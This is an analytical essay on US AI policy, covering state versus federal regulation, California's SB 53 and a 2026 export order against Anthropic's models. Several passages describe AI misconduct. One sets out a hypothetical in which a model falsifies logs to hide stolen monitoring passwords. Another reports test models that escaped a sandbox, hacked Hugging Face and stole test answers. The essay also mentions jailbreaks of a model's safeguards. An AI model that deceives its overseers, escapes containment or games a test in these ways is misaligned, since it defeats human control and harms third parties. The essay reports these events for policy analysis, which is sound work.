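Frontier safety also seems to be a national matter. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. The federal government has intelligence agencies, weapons scientists and the power to negotiate with other countries, which no state can match. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio made the constitutional version of this argument, telling Fortune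 (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that interstate commerce was a federal responsibility.

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce but doesn't require it to, and states can regulate products sold within their borders in the meantime. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Moreno's argument is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a weaker one for blocking the states' rules without replacing them.

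The argument about compliance costs and the argument for national rules also apply to different laws. Start-ups may well struggle with 50 sets of rules on hiring software or chatbots, but California's SB 53 covers only developers of very large models, which nobody can train on a small budget. The case for leaving frontier safety to Washington hardly applies to laws on landlords or insurers, whom states have long regulated. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked both kinds of law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, reports that the strictest proposals had failed and that the laws states did pass were more modest and resembled what companies already did. The patchwork therefore threatens leading developers less than one would expect from the number of bills.

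### Trump's order and Anthropic's political spending

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn of 2025, through the annual defence bill, and again failed to get enough support. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order aimed at "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). He set up the Justice Department task force to sue states and told officials to identify state laws that made models alter truthful answers. He also told them to restrict broadband funding for states that did not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Cruz had tried to apply similar pressure by statute five months earlier.

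The order also called for Congress to pass a single standard that would override conflicting state laws, with protections for children, copyright and communities (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*). The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since the order, and argued again in late November 2026 that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is probably right about the law, but the threat of losing money or facing a federal lawsuit can still discourage a state from passing an AI law.

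In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes federal pre-emption unless Congress passes something stronger than the state laws it would replace. The gift was more than six times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying in 2025. On the other side, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised $125 million to elect candidates who wanted lighter, national rules. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

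Public First Action's first advertisements supported Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. A linked group spent about $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future was campaigning against him.

This spending makes Anthropic's position more credible in one respect, since backing the losing side of a fight with the White House could do a government contractor considerable harm. It is also awkward, because Anthropic argues that AI companies have too much power for governments to leave them unregulated, yet it was using a large company's money to influence who would write the regulations. Anthropic defends the spending by saying that its opponents were already spending much more.

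### What Anthropic would trade

Pre-emption came back to Congress in a different form in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It was the first serious bipartisan proposal to override state laws that Anthropic supported. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill, according to LawAI, the institute where Bullock and Arnold work.

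The draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and imposed federal duties on developers in exchange. This met both of Amodei's 2025 objections, at least in form. A safety group still thought the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

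Six days after the draft came out, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026)). The policy Amodei set out that month required the federal law to be at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, which included compulsory testing by outsiders. It also required pre-emption to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate child safety, consumer protection and anything else outside the federal law's safety functions. These conditions were much stricter than in 2025, when a transparency law would have been enough.

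In September the Senate produced its own draft, from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. A year earlier Cruz had wanted to stop states from regulating AI without replacing their rules with federal ones. Sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

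On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly sharing with congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft's pre-emption clause with the FRONTIER Act's. Both would displace laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, but spare laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Bores, whom Anthropic's money had helped, also criticised the draft.

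The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for safe models or for the evaluators who would check them. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules, and Anthropic had warned for more than a year that Congress was too slow for this technology.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino would accept common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, because he thought a national policy could be stronger and broader than separate state ones. He would not give up state laws on children and whistleblowers, or the common law that lets people sue for harm. He promised to revise the draft bill so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators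 and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino also claimed that Anthropic had said since 2024 that only "a very strong federal standard" could justify overriding state safety laws. "Very strong" overstates the transparency standard Amodei offered in 2025. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the leaked draft was not strong enough either. The draft's defenders could reply that the FRONTIER Act displaced much the same state laws, and that a discussion draft is not a final demand. But drafters usually ask for more than they expect to get, so it was odd for Anthropic to start from a weaker position than a bill already before the House.

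### A floor rather than a ceiling

Six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal safety law. Amodei also returned to pre-emption, writing that because the situation was urgent, any federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

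In American law, the federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Reactor safety is closer to a ceiling, because under the Atomic Energy Act federal regulators set radiation standards and states cannot impose stricter ones. Cimino cited that act in October as a precedent for pre-emption, but by November Amodei wanted a federal AI standard much closer to a floor, like the minimum wage.

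He also wanted companies to remain legally responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He argued that obeying a federal safety law should not protect them from lawsuits, though he didn't think lawsuits alone would make companies safe. This liability protects people in every state, including those whose legislatures never pass an AI law.

The words "mainly" and "most" leave room for a trade. Anthropic could accept a single federal rule on incident reporting, for example, and still call the bill a floor. Mowshowitz would allow pre-emption of frontier laws only on the specific things a federal law already covers, but he was more open to it on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

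The harder problem is getting enough votes in Congress. Cimino had acknowledged in October that some members would hesitate to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. For them, and for many companies, the main reason to accept federal rules is to replace the patchwork of state laws, so they have much less reason to support a bill that lets states go further. If Anthropic insists that federal rules serve only as a minimum, there may be no federal law for some time, and states will continue to regulate AI. By Anthropic's own standards, that is still better than the proposed 2025 moratorium, which would have left neither federal nor state rules.

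## Support for SB 53 and for federal rules

California's SB 53 is the best-known state law in this dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Nine months later, Anthropic was asking for much stricter federal rules.

### What SB 53 requires

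The law's text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later training on the same model counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliated companies' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models' weights from theft. It also covers the dangers of using a model inside the company. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. With each new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk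 assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

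SB 53 does not let the state stop a model release. A company could comply by publishing a framework with low standards and meeting them. Those standards would be public, though, and the law bans materially misleading statements about these risks unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The framework must also describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but the company doesn't have to adopt any of them. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and it must take international thresholds into account. An international body that wrote AI standards would therefore have only an advisory role in California's system.

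### When a company has to report

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

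Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year. It trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then used another 3 × 10^25 to improve the model's coding ability, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. On 3 March its engineers discover that the model, during ordinary coding work inside the company, has been falsifying its activity logs to hide that it had collected the passwords to the company's monitoring system. Nobody has been harmed, so only the fourth category could apply. If the model is also good enough at hacking to attack a power grid, the company would struggle to argue that the risk of catastrophe had not grown.

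The company then has 15 days, until 18 March, to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Its report has to include little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the engineers also found that the model had broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger, the company would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The public might not hear about the incident, since the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

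If the company did not report the incident, the state attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of its revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

An employee might also reveal the incident. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection from punishment covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed it. An engineer on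 another team who noticed the falsified logs would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It repeated that it would prefer a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that the leading developers already published safety frameworks and test results voluntarily, but as their models grew more powerful, they would have more reason to disclose less to keep up with each other. If the law required all of them to disclose, none could gain an advantage by stopping. Anthropic also liked the exemptions for small companies.

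Anthropic wanted three improvements to SB 53. It thought the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules without waiting for new legislation. It did not ask lawmakers to restore the provisions they had just removed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed the changes on lobbying by the technology industry.

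Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut models down, and an assessment of whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to letting the state sue developers over their precautions before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted several of its suggestions, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it the next month.

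Amodei explained in 2026 that he had hesitated because he thought laws written before anyone understood the risks would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He argued that a law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

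This is a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to avoid audits and shutdown plans, which help against many kinds of danger. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. Amodei complained in 2026 that policymakers were at least a year behind the technology, and Anthropic's lukewarm response to SB 1047 may have contributed a little to that delay. Its August letter still leaned towards the bill, which OpenAI opposed.

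### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Amodei says Anthropic also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic at first took no official position on RAISE. When New York's legislature passed the first version in June 2025, Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, although it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

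Anthropic also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds any company offering general-purpose AI models in Europe. The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, and the Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold is one of them.

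The EU's rules are the closest to international regulation that Anthropic has accepted. The EU's AI Office covers 27 countries. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But Anthropic's signature is weak evidence that it would welcome such a regulator elsewhere, since the Act applies to its European business whether it signs or not.

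### Testing modelled on aviation

By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking had convinced Amodei that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed a federal law, modelled on the FAA, that would require developers to submit models above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

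The government could block the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk, or withdraw it afterwards. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and promptly report incidents in the four areas. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

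Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash data and agreed tests for parts such as wings and engines. AI evaluators have much less to go on, and a government that can block a release needs to explain what counts as passing. Delegating the work can also be risky. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's testers would be outsiders, but private evaluators who depended on AI companies for business could come under similar pressure. The government would need to set standards for them, which Anthropic's October draft did not provide for.

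### SB 53 in its first year

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The first public allegation of a breach came the following February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the watchdog had misread it, according to Fortune (2026).

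In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It turned off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

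Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against the incident definition, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exemption for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. State officials were more definite, and one told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

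OpenAI and Hugging Face revealed the breach themselves. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar escapes, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The law lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but has no provision for telling a foreign government whose citizens were affected.

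The state has used other powers instead. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too.

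In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) shows that he is relying partly on public nuisance, a legal claim much older than SB 53. California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53 yet.

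### Is the law too weak?

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law did not forbid companies to release models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI also thought Congress would be too slow to keep such a law up to date, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year.

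SB 53 also lets companies lower their own standards if they publish their reasons. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it holds a company only to its current framework.

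SB 53's defenders say it was right to start with disclosure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this leaves developers room to experiment and lets lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers (Ziosi, 2026), says lawmakers can lock in bad policy if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence they need. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. He also helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law.

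That defence would be stronger if the law had gathered the evidence. Lawmakers needed to know about events like the Hugging Face breach, but California had no right to a report on it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state often can't tell whether an incident involved deception until it has the information that a report would contain. They would require reports of surprising or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, and let regulators investigate and adjust the definition. Anthropic had asked for updatable rules in 2025 but had not objected to the narrow definition.

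### Does it favour large companies?

David Sacks, who blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation, also accused it of using fear to win rules that would suit it. This is a weak criticism of SB 53 as it stands, because a start-up with little revenue has few duties under the law even if it trains a frontier model. Anthropic's advantage is over rivals of its own size. It said the law would mostly formalise what it already did, so it had less to change than a competitor that had published little.

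The criticism applies more strongly to stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. It said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, but accepted that they might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

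A revenue threshold reduces this problem but leaves a safety gap. SB 53's preamble states that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law. Anthropic's June proposal set its threshold by compute, which would cover a small company that had trained a very large model. Such a company would already have spent heavily on chips and could probably afford a test.

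### The five principles

California was the first to act after the summer's incidents. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

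In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published later that month, Amodei offered what he called an early outline of legislation with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would face testing and auditing.
- They would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic has already given this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.
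- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would provide for pacing, so that the most capable models did not advance faster than safety work could follow.

Amodei still opposed a halt, but he was now convinced that AI developers needed to slow down. His June proposal had focused on model releases. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while one of them was still unreleased, so blocking releases would have come too late. Embedded evaluators could have watched the tests as they happened, and a speed limit would apply to research that never leaves the company.

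A speed limit would be much harder to write than a rule about releases, which happen on a known date. Amodei wrote in June that AI was already producing most of the code at major AI companies. Regulators would have to decide how much of the remaining work people must do, and then inspect research that companies guard very closely.

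## The 2026 US restriction on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the federal government withdraw unsafe AI models from the market. That same month the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, using export laws that the company had spent more than a year asking it to tighten.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added strong safeguards, including classifiers (small AI systems that block requests resembling hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

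*A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon's researchers had found jailbreaks, prompts that got Fable 5 to give out restricted information about cyberattacks. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to check, and the agency agreed that someone could remove the safeguards.

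The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, a Friday. In a letter to Amodei, Lutnick required a licence before the company exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as Bloomberg (2026) quoted it. The term "foreign person" covered nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

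Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

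### Washington's case for acting alone

David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico, in remarks reprinted by IAPP, that the government turned to the controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. The official's and the source's accounts could both be true if the hours of calls were about Amazon's jailbreak and nobody told Anthropic what the government feared from it.

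In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to them. The officials have published no evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

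The general case for speed is stronger than the evidence for this particular threat. If a jailbreak unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities, a foreign intelligence service could use it within hours to find unpatched flaws. Consulting allies would have taken days, and attackers would have learned from any leak what to look for. Only the United States had legal power over the company. Anthropic had spent months warning people about what Mythos could do. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, said this had "pushed and forced" Trump's officials to act, according to The National (2026).

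Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak was much less serious than this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Chinese spies would have gained nothing from this example that they couldn't get from a Chinese model. The government may have feared that the same jailbreak would unlock more, but it hasn't explained why.

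A ban on foreigners was also a strange remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the flawed model while a British hospital lost it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no tool except private letters like this one. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and explicitly barred mandatory licensing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

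Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The government later asked OpenAI, too, to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which is some evidence that it was being cautious.

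### Is using a model an export?

Commerce usually restricts a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells an exporter that it needs a licence. It has often sent these letters to firms selling chips or chip-making machines to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had apparently never used before. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on military intelligence users in listed countries. Canada and France are not listed, so it is a weak basis for cutting off Canadians and the French.

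Anthropic also may not be exporting anything when a foreigner uses Claude. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Under the same interpretation, Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that some members of Congress think BIS lacks that power.

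Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can copy the model through distillation, as Anthropic has often complained. But the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner compiled software in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration had dropped it, so Lutnick had to find another basis for the restriction.

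Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question probably remains unresolved.

### How the restriction ended

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June by letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable for four more days.

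By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, although another part of the department had treated the old ones as an emergency.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

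- It would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
- It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability because weaker models did just as well. A shared scale would have made the argument on 12 June clearer but would not have settled it, because the two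 sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do and neither had to accept the other's tests.

### How allies reacted

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Fortune (2026)). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it yet, but a later order could do far more damage.

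The G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was good that Washington took the dangers seriously, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded for shared access and promised more money for French AI in case he didn't get it.

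Trump, Lutnick and Amodei all attended a working lunch on AI on the 17th, but the order "wasn't addressed head-on", according to Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who was there. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that the European Union also avoided a public quarrel. Europeans lobbied instead for a scheme under which Washington would treat friendly countries or companies as trusted partners. This was sensible for governments that wanted something from Trump, but it left the United States to decide who would be exempt.

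The G7 leaders produced no binding agreement on frontier models. Macron said that democracies would build a platform to set common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to work on it (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). The G7 has no formal powers, as the Danish newspaper B.T. pointed out in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). It coordinates policy among governments that choose to cooperate.

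### What Amodei told the G7

Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios' *New global order* (2026) takes this as a call for democracies to stay together against authoritarian governments. He said he understood why countries wanted to keep AI from "getting into the wrong hands", according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. With Trump sitting opposite him, this was a mild criticism of the order. It was also advice to Europeans who had begun to talk about building their own AI, which would lose Anthropic customers.

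Amodei asked for cooperation on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence, and for a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). He also wanted a shared framework for controlling access to the most powerful models, according to Quartz (2026). This request came closest to addressing the allies' complaint, because shared rules might have stopped one government from cutting off the others. But nobody who described the closed lunch to reporters mentioned a permanent body to run the framework, and Amodei wanted the United States to lead the effort.

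Sam Altman went further and proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Quartz called this a standing body for oversight, which overstates the proposal, since the forum would have had no say over access. Demis Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

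Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). But Mensch warned that owning and enforcing the standards was a good way for American companies to become unassailable abroad. His company, Mistral, competes with them, but the events of the previous week made his warning hard to dismiss. On the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

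### The power and its use

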